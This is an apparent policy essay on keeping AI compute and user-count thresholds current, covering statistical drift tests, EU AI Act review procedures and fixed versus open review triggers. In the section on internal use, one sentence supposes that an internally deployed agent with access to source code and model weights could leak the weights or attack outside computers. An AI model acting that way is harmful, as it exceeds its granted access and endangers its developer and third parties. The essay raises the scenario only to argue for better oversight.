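Suppose a service has 41.3 million direct users, as ChatGPT search did in early 2025. The rest of this example is invented. A browser maker adds a panel that opens the service's own page, and five million people use it each month. Two million of them also use the service directly. A phone company's assistant sends questions to the service but displays the answers in its own design. It has four million users, including 1.5 million who use the service directly. Nobody uses both the panel and the assistant.

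| Who counts | Monthly users | Against a line of 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| Direct users only | 41.3 million | Below |
| Direct users and the browser panel, each person once | 44.3 million | Below |
| Direct users, the browser panel and the phone assistant, each person once | 46.8 million | Above |
| The three totals added together | 50.3 million | Above |

The second row is probably right under the DSA. Husovec argues that people who see a platform's content embedded elsewhere should count if the content appears in the platform's own interface, and arguably not otherwise. The argument is about platforms, but the definition for search engines also refers to results on the search engine's own "online interface", so the phone assistant's users would be left out. The third row makes more sense for an AI law, because the same model produces a faulty or dangerous answer whichever company designs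 the screen.

The overlap is hard to find because the service receives the phone company's requests but may not know who sent them. Matching people across companies would require tracking that the DSA's counting rules don't authorise. An AI law could borrow the reasoning in Zalando's case and count every user of a partner as a new person unless the developer shows otherwise. This would produce the 50.3 million in the last row, which is too high but would give the developer a reason to find a more accurate figure.

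A survey could estimate, without tracking anybody, what share of the partners' nine million users also use the service directly. The service has more than 45 million users as long as that share is below about 59%. In this example the true share is 39%. Surveying a random sample of 2,000 of the partners' users would normally estimate it to within about two percentage points, which is easily accurate enough to show that the service has more than 45 million users.

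### Internal use and open-weight models

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. During that time the model has no customers and earns no revenue of its own, but it may have access that no customer would get, such as to the company's source code and the weights of other models. An agent with that access could leak the weights or attack outside computers while the user count was still zero.

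Of the measures in the first table, only tokens and compute can capture internal deployment, and only if the developer reports all use, not just sales. Even then, a large total could come from harmless data processing. A count of running agents and a list of the important systems they can change without a person's approval would be more informative. California's required risk summaries are hard to compare from year to year. Ansari cites a legal analysis which found that the EU AI Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. How those obligations would work once a model is running has yet to be worked out.

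The developer of an open-weight model can't see how many people use downloaded copies, and download counts can overstate or understate use. A company with 100 servers that each fetch a model every morning would produce 3,000 downloads in a 30-day month, while a bank might download the same model once and use it to answer two million customers. People also share copies directly and publish modified versions under other names, so the original file's download count misses some use.

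Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers can report how many tokens they process, which gives the regulator a minimum estimate of use. Surveys of businesses could add some of the use on private machines, though people who use the models for crime are unlikely to answer. Ansari discusses the argument that capable open-weight models make supervising AI through a few large cloud companies partly obsolete. If a model has dangerous abilities, it is safest to assume that its potential reach has no limit once its weights are public. A low download count shouldn't exempt it from any duty, since the developer can't recall the copies if the count later rises.

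## Setting tests that show when the figures have drifted

Suppose lawmakers assumed that the compute needed for a dangerous ability would fall by about two-fifths in six months, but it fell by half. The difference could be the start of a faster trend, an error in one company's figures, or chance. An official who decides which it is after seeing the figure will come under pressure from everyone with something to gain or lose. A deviation test removes most of the official's discretion by setting in advance how far an indicator may move from its baseline, and for how long, before the change counts as drift.

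### The parts of a test

| Part | What it fixes | Example for algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The path that the law's authors assumed | The compute needed for a fixed set of test scores falls threefold a year |
| Tolerance | How far the indicator may depart from that path | A factor of two |
| Persistence rule | How long the departure must last | Two quarters in a row |
| Data source | Whose figures to use, and how they count compute | Developers' confidential filings, under the counting rule that applied when the baseline was set |
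| Date of measurement | Which period the figure covers, and when officials read it | Models released by the end of the quarter, as recorded 30 days later |
| Who declares the result | The official whose finding is final | An auditor outside the office that enforces the law |

The date of a count matters because records keep changing. Epoch AI's counts of notable models dip in recent years, and it believes this is mostly because some models take years to gather the citations or users they need to qualify. A count of notable 2026 models taken in January 2027 would probably be lower than one taken a year later, even if both were done carefully.

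Officials should settle all six parts before the data arrive. In the example below, the largest fall in any quarter is 0.30. Someone who had already seen that figure could choose a limit of 0.29 to start a review or 0.32 to avoid one, and could defend either as reasonable. A test designed to have a 5% chance of a false alarm also has that chance only if nobody chose the limit by looking at the results.

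The baseline must also stay fixed. If the compute needed for an ability falls ninefold in a year and officials adopt that rate as the new baseline, another ninefold fall the next year will pass the test. Developers will then need 1/81 of the original compute, although the legislature expected them to need 1/9.

A baseline doesn't have to be the best available forecast. Threefold a year is at the low end of estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency, but it is still widely used, and legislators could easily have relied on it. If the true rate was tenfold, the test would fail early, and the legislature would learn that it had based its threshold on a mistaken assumption.

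California's SB 53 supplies two of the six parts. The California Department of Technology must assess the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and send its recommendations to the legislature. The statute lists factors for the department to consider but sets no baseline, tolerance or persistence rule, so two careful officials could read the same evidence and make opposite recommendations.

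### Three designs from factory statistics

Manufacturers have the same problem when a machine starts to wear. The parts a machine makes always vary slightly, and manufacturers need to notice when the variation is no longer just random. Statisticians have developed three standard charts for this.

Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced the simplest test for drift in the 1920s. A Shewhart chart compares each new measurement with a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations from the expected value. The standard deviation measures how widely the measurements typically scatter. The chart catches large, sudden changes but doesn't use earlier measurements.

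The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses. After each measurement x, the running sum S becomes

S(new) = the larger of 0 and S(old) + x − b − k

Here b is the baseline and k is the slack, an allowance for ordinary scatter. The chart signals drift when S passes a limit, h. Because S can't go below zero, a long period without drift doesn't build up a negative total that would hide a later change.

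The third design, the exponentially weighted moving average, dates from 1959. It blends each measurement with the previous average:

Z(new) = λ × x + (1 − λ) × Z(old)

If λ is 0.2, the latest measurement has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on back.

These charts, and the methods for calculating their false alarm rates, are standard statistics. Applying them to AI thresholds is a suggestion rather than established practice, and no regulator has adopted the baselines and limits in the examples below.

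Efficiency multiplies from year to year, so base-10 logarithms are easier to work with because they turn multiplication into addition. A tenfold fall is 1, and a threefold fall is about 0.48, so the baseline of threefold a year is 0.12 a quarter. Suppose the observed falls over four quarters are 0.12, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.28. The Shewhart chart has a limit of 0.32. The CUSUM has a slack of 0.05 and a limit of 0.30. The weighted average starts at 0.12, with a λ of 0.2 and a limit of 0.187.

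| Quarter | Observed fall | Shewhart (limit 0.32) | CUSUM (limit 0.30) | Weighted average (limit 0.187) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | Below | 0 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Below | 0.08 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 0.30 | Below | 0.21 | 0.177 |
| 4 | 0.28 | Below | 0.32: fires | 0.197: fires |

In the second quarter, for example, the CUSUM adds 0.25 − 0.12 − 0.05, which is 0.08. The Shewhart chart never signals a change, although the falls add up to 0.95, an almost ninefold drop in a year. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start now takes about 1.1 × 10^25. At the baseline rate, it would take 3.3 × 10^25.

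Some evidence supports the slack of 0.05. The 2024 study that estimated an annual gain of about threefold had a confidence interval of 1.8 to 5.3, which is 0.06 to 0.18 a quarter. Adding the slack to the baseline gives 0.17, so the CUSUM accumulates only when the quarterly fall exceeds 0.17, close to the top of that interval.

### How sensitive to make the test

A lower limit catches drift sooner but gives more false alarms. The Shewhart and weighted-average limits above are based on a standard deviation of about 0.067 for quarterly falls. The table uses the same value, except in its third column, and treats the scatter as bell-shaped and each quarter as independent. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation.

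| Test | Average time to a false alarm | The same, with twice the scatter | Average time to notice a rise from 3-fold to 5.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, limit 0.32 | 185 years | Under 4 years | 11 years |
| CUSUM, limit 0.30 | About 1,100 years | About 8 years | Just under 4 years |
| CUSUM, limit 0.20 | About 110 years | About 4 years | About 2.5 years |

The Shewhart chart is far too slow for a change of this size. In 11 years of 5.6-fold annual gains, the compute needed for an ability would fall by a factor of more than 100 million. Even four years is a long time in AI, so the lower CUSUM limit looks better if the scatter really is that small. It would also have raised the alarm one quarter earlier in the worked example, when the sum reached 0.21. But if the scatter is twice as large, false alarms come about once every four years instead of once a century. An office should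 therefore measure the scatter in its data before it chooses a limit.

Frequent testing adds to the false alarms that come from having several indicators. An office that tests four independent indicators every quarter runs 16 tests a year. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the year is

1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56%

To bring the annual chance of a false alarm down to 5%, the office would have to cut the chance in each test to about 0.3%, which would make real drift much harder to detect.

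A persistence rule, which raises an alarm only when an indicator fails two quarters in a row, is often a better remedy. It cuts the chance of a false alarm across all four indicators over a year from 56% to about 3%. However, it delays any alarm by at least one quarter, and it helps less if the same mistake affects both quarters. For example, an office that used the same wrong estimate of a company's chips in both quarters could see two failures caused by one error.

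### Few models and rough estimates

Frontier training runs provide far fewer measurements than a factory, which can measure thousands of parts a day. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. In many quarters nobody will set a new record for the least compute needed to reach a given score, and then a year's progress will show up all at once.

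This can cause a false alarm even if progress is exactly on the baseline. Suppose the measured falls are 0, 0, 0 and 0.48, which add up to the expected threefold gain. The 0.48 is above the Shewhart limit. The CUSUM also raises an alarm, jumping from 0 to 0.31, because the three quarters with no fall do not offset the large one. Only the weighted average stays below its limit, at 0.145.

A badly written persistence rule can cause the opposite error, missing a sudden jump. If a new method cut the compute needed for an ability fivefold in one quarter, a fall of 0.70, and progress then returned to 0.12 a quarter, a rule that required two abnormal falls in a row would never fire. From then on, developers would need only about 25% of the compute that the baseline implied, so the threshold would miss models it was meant to catch.

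Testing the total gap between the indicator and its baseline path, as well as the latest change, solves both problems. After the year of uneven progress, the gap is zero. After the jump, it is 0.58 and stays there, so a persistence rule applied to the gap would trigger in the second quarter. The charts in the worked example detect changes in the rate of progress, but a law's coverage depends on how far progress has gone. The gap therefore matters more than the latest change, and the CUSUM is useful mainly as an early warning.

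Errors in the compute estimates are a bigger obstacle. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from test scores for models whose true figures it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or 0.34 in base-10 logarithms. This is nearly three times the fall expected in a quarter. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

Better estimates are still too rough for quarterly testing. Epoch AI's "confident" records have a threefold margin of error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.41, six times the figure used to set the limits above. Even the 30% margin that the EU allows its providers is 0.11 on the same scale, about as large as the expected fall.

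Drift is easier to detect over a longer period, because the gap can grow while the error stays the same size. If the real rate is ninefold a year and the baseline is threefold, the gap grows by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. With "confident" estimates, the gap would take about 21 months to reach twice the standard deviation of the error. A regulator that relies on outside estimates should therefore test efficiency every year or two. Quarterly tests make sense only with developers' own figures, which have different problems.

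Estimates of the most efficient model's training compute are also biased. If ten models all took the same compute to train and a regulator has a "confident" estimate for each, the lowest estimate will on average be nearly three times too low, because picking the lowest tends to pick a large underestimate. This bias affects a proposal by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which sets out how governments could halt the largest training runs. They suggest adjusting the compute threshold when a model uses less compute than the previous best to reach a given level of performance on a broad set of capability tests. They add that the tests are imprecise enough to need a substantial safety margin.

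Linking the threshold to measured efficiency is sensible, and more definite than asking an expert panel to pick a new number. But with no tolerance or persistence rule, a single model whose training compute was underestimated could lower the threshold. Waiting until a second developer reached the same level with similar compute would guard against that. It would also delay the response to a real breakthrough, which matters more if the law is meant to prevent dangerous training than if it only requires reports.

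Counts of models are easier to measure accurately than efficiency, but small counts vary a lot by chance. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected number. Epoch AI found that, in the median year, three notable models used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. With three expected, the upper limit on a Shewhart control chart is 3 + 3 × √3, or 8.2, so the chart would flag a high count only if there were nine or more such models. The lower limit is below zero, so the chart would not flag even a year with none.

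Counts are higher at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports an average of roughly two new models a month above that threshold in 2024, or six a quarter, which puts the limit at 13.3. If the true rate doubled to 12 a quarter, the count would have only about a one in three chance of crossing the limit in any given quarter. A CUSUM would detect the change more reliably. Rival companies sometimes release models within days of each other, so quarterly counts probably vary more than the square-root rule implies.

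### Combining indicators

If an office acts when any one of its four indicators fails its test, it faces the 56% false alarm rate above. Waiting until two fail in the same quarter would cut the rate to about 5% a year. That rule would work well if all four indicators measured the same thing, but a leap in efficiency might change only one of them, and the rule would then miss one of the most important kinds of drift.

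A single weighted score has a worse flaw. If it counts overreach as positive and missed models as negative, the two can cancel out and leave the score near zero even when the law is failing in both ways.

Testing each indicator separately and dividing the acceptable number of false alarms among them is safer. Efficiency could have the most sensitive test, since a mistaken review does far less harm than a dangerous model that no law covers. The test for the count of covered models could require stronger evidence, because the main harm from covering too many is extra paperwork. Officials can still use the other indicators to interpret an alarm.

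### Forecasts as baselines

A legislature that set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP had at least a vague idea of how many models would cross it, and a published forecast can make that idea precise. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the year's other models will be distributed below that maximum as they have been since 2010, and counts how many exceed each threshold.

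In the median scenario, 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, has about 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. The aggressive scenario has about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

The method's errors on past data are a better basis for the tolerance than those two scenarios, which Epoch AI describes as plausible extremes. A test that accepted anything from 10 to 80 models would hardly ever fail. When Epoch AI applied a simplified version of its method to data up to 2022 and predicted the number of new models in 2024, it was wrong by an average of five models across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, it was wrong by 8.5. So the tolerance should widen for later years, or the law should set dates in advance for replacing the forecast.

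The baseline and the data also have to follow the same counting rules. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3. Epoch AI also counts only models that are publicly known and notable. When it published the forecast, it knew of at least 324 models probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them met its standard for notability. An official who compared the forecast with a list of every model and variant would mistake a difference in definitions for drift.

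The forecast is hard to compare with actual counts because the counts are uncertain. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that level but couldn't rule out. If the list missed nothing and every inclusion was right, the true number was between 33 and 55. But at least one of the 33, Inflection-2.5, may have been below the threshold. Inflection said that the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI entered it at exactly 10^25, reasoning that it must have taken at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2.

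If models above 10^25 FLOP had kept arriving at the 2024 pace of two a month, there would be about 69 by the end of 2026. This baseline is crude, and checking it would require a new list made in the same way.

There is less evidence at 10^26 FLOP. Only two of the 33 models had estimates above that level: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Eight others had no numerical estimate. The July 2026 comparison on Mondaq still described the number of models above 10^26 as a handful, while the median forecast was 10 by the start of that year and 30 by the end.

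Taken at face value, the count is well behind the forecast. The forecast's median scenario assumes that the number of notable models grows by 18% a year, which looks wrong for 2025. Stanford HAI found that developers released fewer notable models that year than in 2024, and that a small number of organisations increasingly dominated the frontier. That is closer to the conservative scenario. However, leading developers disclose so little that several models may have passed 10^26 without appearing in any public count. A test on these figures would fail, but it would not show whether companies were training fewer large models or only publishing less about them.

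California's transparency reports could provide a better count, since only models above the threshold need a report. Officials should also write down the assumptions behind a forecast and track them. The fall in new models was visible a year before the 2027 count is due.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

Belfield wrote that policymakers intended the 10^26 threshold to rise over time, so that it would affect only a few frontier systems. None of the state laws raises it automatically. A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would rise as larger models were trained.

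The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so this relative threshold would start at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The table uses that rate to project both kinds of threshold. Its last column shows the compute needed to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in the first year, if efficiency improves threefold a year.

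| Years from the start | Fixed threshold | A tenth of the largest run | Compute needed for the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After two years, a developer could match the original model using a ninth of the compute set by the fixed threshold, which is less than a hundredth of that set by the relative one. A law meant to cover a fixed level of ability would need a threshold that fell, as in the last column, and would gradually cover a great many ordinary models.

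The relative threshold is better at limiting the number of models covered, which suits a regulator with a small staff. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 new models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, while the total above 10^26 FLOP has passed 200.

A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run can also move abruptly. Before Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the highest estimate for any released model on Epoch AI's list was 5 × 10^25, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Grok-3 would have raised the threshold from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both then in wide use, would have dropped below it even though their capabilities had not changed. A law could reduce such jumps by averaging the largest few runs or by limiting how far the threshold may rise in a year.

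A developer planning a training run would also have trouble knowing whether a relative threshold applied, because that would depend on what its rivals were training in secret. Grok 4 is the largest known run, but other companies may well have trained larger models since. A regulator would have to collect companies' compute figures confidentially and announce the threshold on a set date, perhaps once a year.

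Fixed and relative thresholds need different deviation tests. A rising count of covered models is a useful sign of overreach under a fixed threshold, but under a relative one the count stays fairly small by design and so gives little warning of problems. The regulator would instead have to test the most capable models that the law no longer covers and check whether any had reached the abilities that originally worried the legislature.

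## What should happen when a test is triggered

A failed test shows that something the legislature assumed is no longer true, but officials may do nothing about it unless the law specifies a response. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* describes a "regulate-and-forget" mindset, in which regulators design a rule and then fail to monitor, evaluate or update it. It adds that member countries still lag in evaluating rules after adoption.

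### Four possible responses

| Response | Likely speed | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a finding | Weeks | The office's superiors, by delaying it |
| Open a mandatory review | Six months to a year | The reviewing body, by missing its deadline or recommending nothing; the legislature, by ignoring the result |
| Change the number by secondary legislation | In the EU, drafting time plus three to six months | The Commission, by not starting; Parliament or the Council, by objecting; the courts |
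| Change the number automatically | On the date set in the law | The legislature, by amending the law; the courts |

Publishing a finding does not commit anyone to act, so it is quick and suits cases where the evidence is uncertain. It also creates a dated record that officials knew about the problem. A mandatory review puts more pressure on the government because a named body has to answer a question by a deadline. But that body may have no power to act on its answer. California's yearly review, for example, ends in recommendations to the legislature.

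Secondary legislation consists of rules that an executive body makes under powers delegated by the legislature. It lets experts weigh the evidence and choose a new number without reopening the whole law, but the main risk is that they never start the review.

An automatic change removes that risk, but it also writes any measurement error into the law. If a formula lowered a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in line with algorithmic efficiency, after a year the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^25 at a threefold annual gain and 5 × 10^24 at a twentyfold gain, and both rates are plausible. Automatic changes work better for quantities that an independent body already measures well. For example, a legislature could safely link the American states' revenue threshold of $500 million to the official inflation rate.

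### How eight EU laws provide for change

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) examines whether the EU's recent digital laws contain the parts they need to keep up with technology. It covers eight laws adopted between 2022 and 2024: the AI Act, the DSA, the Digital Markets Act, the Data Act, the Data Governance Act, the Chips Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers the computer systems of financial firms. It scores each law on fourteen criteria in four groups.

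| Group | Criteria | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A duty to collect data on the law's effects; real-time data; machine-readable reports | About three-quarters of the laws require some data collection. Only the DSA requires real-time monitoring, and only of very large services. Two laws require machine-readable reports |
| Triggers | Defined indicators; a timetable for reviews; whether revision is a duty or an option | Only the AI Act and the Chips Act define indicators. Most reviews come every three to five years. Six laws use phrases such as "where appropriate" that leave the decision open |
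| Means of change | The procedure; the areas open to secondary legislation; which parts can change; whether rules can tighten, loosen or both | Six laws put no limit on what can change, but the most basic changes need full legislation. The Commission can alter annexes of the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, but not their core definitions |
| Learning | A body that proposes changes; who can start a revision; consultation; impact assessments | Only the Commission can start a revision under any of the eight. The AI Act has the most developed advisory bodies |

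The Chips Act, which supports Europe's semiconductor industry, has good indicators but no trigger. Its Annex II lists figures such as the number of organisations taking part, private co-investment, access to shared facilities, training results and venture capital for small companies. The public-private body that runs much of the programme must report on them every year. If venture capital fell to nothing, the body would have to report it, but nobody would have to act. One added sentence could make the figure a trigger, for example by requiring a review within three months if venture capital stayed below a stated level for two years.

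The AI Act has the same defect because it sets no level for any of its indicators, which include the resources of national regulators, the pattern of penalties and the state of technical standards. Schrepel's criteria also measure what the laws contain rather than how well officials use them, so a law gets credit for a review timetable even if the Commission misses the dates.

Only the Commission can start changes, partly because the EU's treaties give it the sole right to propose most legislation. An individual law couldn't easily give that power to national governments, but it could let them require the Commission to conduct a review and publish the result.

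### Schrepel's principles and triggers

Schrepel draws four design principles from complexity science, the study of systems whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts alone:

- **Modular rules.** The law separates essentials, such as fundamental rights, from technical details that officials can change quickly. Compute thresholds belong in the second group.
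- **Distributed sensing.** Regulators receive a continuous flow of machine-readable data instead of occasional written reports. Providers of high-risk AI systems, for instance, would keep a data connection open to national authorities.
- **Several triggers.** Different bodies can start a review, for different kinds of reason.
- **Institutional memory.** Each law has an expert body that records what worked, and a European board looks for conflicts between laws. A public log gives the evidence and reasons for every change.

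Under the proposal's third principle, a review would begin automatically if an indicator crossed a set level. Examples include market concentration above a limit, compliance costs above the original projection, harmful incidents reaching a critical frequency, and a rate of innovation below its historical average. For small companies, rules would ease once compliance costs passed a certain share of revenue.

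Reviews would also follow a timetable, perhaps every year for technical annexes, every three years for operating rules and every five for the core of the law. At each review, officials would have to propose a change or publicly justify keeping the rule as it was. This modest requirement is probably the most useful of the proposals, because officials could not leave a rule unchanged simply by doing nothing. Emergencies would have a faster procedure.

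National governments could also demand a review if together they represented at least 35% of the EU's population. This would end the Commission's monopoly but also help governments lobbying for their own companies. Germany and France together have about a third of the population, so they would need only one more country the size of Belgium.

None of the example triggers has a numerical threshold. Setting one would raise the same problems with baselines, tolerances and false alarms as any deviation test.

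### What the EU has done with its powers

The AI Act gives the Commission strong power to change the compute threshold but puts very little pressure on it to do so. According to the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. "Shall" creates a duty, but "when necessary" lets the Commission decide when that duty arises. "State of the art" could also justify either raising the threshold as leading developers use more compute, or lowering it as better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous.

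The Commission makes such changes through delegated acts. Under Article 97, as amended by the *Digital Omnibus on AI* in July 2026, Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. That power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

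Six months is quick for legislation, but if efficiency improves threefold to twentyfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 1.7 to 4.5 while the change waited for approval. A delegated act should therefore set the threshold that officials expect to need when it takes effect, rather than the one needed when drafting began.

The Act's review clause may leave the compute threshold unreviewed until 2029. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to assess two lists each year: prohibited practices, and the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as certain uses of AI in hiring. The threshold is on neither list. A wider report is due by 2 August 2028, but it covers the headings in Annex III, transparency rules and the system of supervision. Only the general evaluation due by 2 August 2029 is clearly broad enough to include the threshold.

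The Commission considered changing the threshold but had not done so by late July 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that it would brief national governments in September on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and at least one lobbying paper in Germany called for 10^26. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for companies to contest their classification. In a study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

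The first yearly review, due in August 2025, was also late. *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had told a member of the European Parliament it would finish the review the following spring. The European Commission's *Rapport adopté en application de l’article 112, paragraphe 1* (2026) reached the Council on 20 May 2026, about nine months after the deadline, but Article 112 sets no penalty for delay.

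By then legislators had gone ahead without it. The Commission had acknowledged in its letter that the existing prohibitions didn't cover sexual deepfakes, and Parliament and national governments were already negotiating an explicit ban. They added it to the package of amendments adopted on 8 July 2026, which the Commission had proposed only the previous November. The ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it applies from 2 December 2026. Full legislation is supposed to be slower than the procedure for the compute threshold, but it produced a new prohibition in under eight months, while the threshold procedure produced nothing in a year. Political demand seems to have mattered more than the length of the procedure, and sexual deepfakes provoke much more public anger than a technical threshold does.

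Staffing may be part of the explanation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates AI models had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers over the largest models began on 2 August. The July amendments require "adequate resources" for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but give no figure. A team that small could easily put off a review that had no deadline.

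### Fixed triggers or open standards

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, draw on the same science as Schrepel but reach a different view of triggers. They note that the AI Act doesn't specify what information the EU would need before adding or removing a high-risk use. Schrepel treats this vagueness as a failure, but Kolt and colleagues say it isn't necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency will miss some. Open standards, which let officials respond to whatever they learn, may be preferable on balance.

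They still want officials to act quickly. They argue that damage in a connected system can grow exponentially, while the cost of precautions grows steadily. If the harm from a faulty AI system doubles every week, a four-week delay makes it 16 times larger, whereas four weeks of extra safeguards cost about four times as much as one week. Regulators should therefore be willing to act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from adversarial testing. Both camps want earlier action but disagree about whether a fixed test or an official's judgement is more likely to produce it.

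Fixed triggers are better for legal certainty. Training a large model takes months of planning, and a developer that can see an indicator approaching its limit has some warning that the rules may change. It is well established in EU case law that people must be able to know what the law requires of them. Schrepel's study argues that publishing the conditions for change satisfies this principle without freezing the rules. The benefit is limited if the trigger only opens a review, because the developer learns when the rules might change but not how.

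*Political delay* also counts against open standards. Kolt and colleagues' argument depends on officials using their discretion to act early. The Commission had discretion to revise the compute threshold, and experts and governments asked it to, but it left the threshold unchanged. It may have had good reasons, since the requests conflicted, but it never had to give them. A fixed trigger combined with a duty to explain would have required it to do so.

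Fixed tests and open standards are more evenly matched on *capture*, meaning undue influence by the regulated industry. Companies can lobby officials over every decision under an open standard, whereas under a fixed test they have to persuade the legislature when it writes the test, before anyone knows which companies it will hurt. They can still influence the data that go into the test afterwards. With a fixed test, a journalist or a rival company can also point out when an indicator has plainly crossed its limit and no review has begun.

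Fixed triggers do worst with *unforeseen change*. A trigger based on the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would have given no warning of reasoning models, which improved by using more compute after training. Schrepel's emergency procedure helps only partly, because legislators must define the emergencies in advance.

Broad wording has failed too. The first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by purpose, such as healthcare or policing, and was deliberately light on technical detail so that it would last. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could give medical advice, write software and compose poems, so it had no single purpose to classify, and even a flexible reading of the original categories would not have solved the problem. Legislators had to add a new chapter on general-purpose models, which includes the compute threshold. This was fairly easy only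 because the Act hadn't yet passed.

The case against detailed rules is weaker for a trigger that only opens a review, because it needs only a few indicators that are likely to move when the law is going wrong. It doesn't have to anticipate every danger or contain the right answer. The evidence from the EU suggests that legislators should use fixed triggers to force a review and a reasoned decision, and let officials judge what the new rule should be. Officials should also be free to open a review when no indicator has moved, since the next important change may be in something nobody thought to measure.

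The law should also set a consequence for missing a deadline. For example, an expert panel's recommendation could go straight to the legislature if the regulator has not responded within six months.

### Rules that move in only one direction

Some review powers allow officials only to tighten a rule, or only to loosen it. A rule that can only be tightened will eventually burden activities that have turned out to be harmless, while one that can only be loosened can't be adapted to new dangers. Article 7(3) of the AI Act allows the Commission to remove a high-risk use from Annex III when it no longer poses a significant risk, so Schrepel is wrong to object that the Commission can only add uses.

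Random error makes the problem worse. If the threshold can only fall, the lowest estimate so far becomes permanent, and the lowest of several rough estimates is usually too low. If the threshold can also rise, a higher estimate the next year can offset one that was too low.

The Commission may move the EU's compute threshold either way, but lobbying could still push it upward. Companies near the threshold gain from a higher number, while the people whom a lower number would protect are scattered and mostly unaware of the issue. Schrepel's study describes the opposite pressure, in which a strict rule in an ordinary statute tends to stay because relaxing it takes as much legislative work as passing it did. That is a reason to put technical thresholds in secondary legislation, where officials can correct a mistake in either direction.

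There is a case for making rules easier to tighten than to loosen when delay could be catastrophic. A regulator could be given the power to lower a threshold immediately for 12 months, after which the old threshold would return unless the legislature confirmed the change. The expiry date would keep a change prompted by a false alarm from becoming permanent.

### Laws that take effect when a condition is met

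A legislature can also pass a rule now and delay its effect until a specified condition is met. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany recommends laws structured as decision trees, with different branches for different futures. For example, extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich would begin automatically if AI caused heavy job losses, while other policies would apply if employment grew. Rules on AI models could also become stricter as the models became more capable.

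Several leading AI companies have already voluntarily promised to put specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. As Skladany points out, such promises don't bind every developer, carry no penalties and leave each company to decide what is sufficient. A law would fix all three problems. It would also give companies advance notice of the rules and let legislators vote without first agreeing on which future was most likely.

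*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes an "automatability trigger", which would delay a rule until AI could do most of the work of complying with it. The essay's example is a bill that would penalise the unauthorised export of weights for models that cost more than about $10 million in compute to train and make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%.

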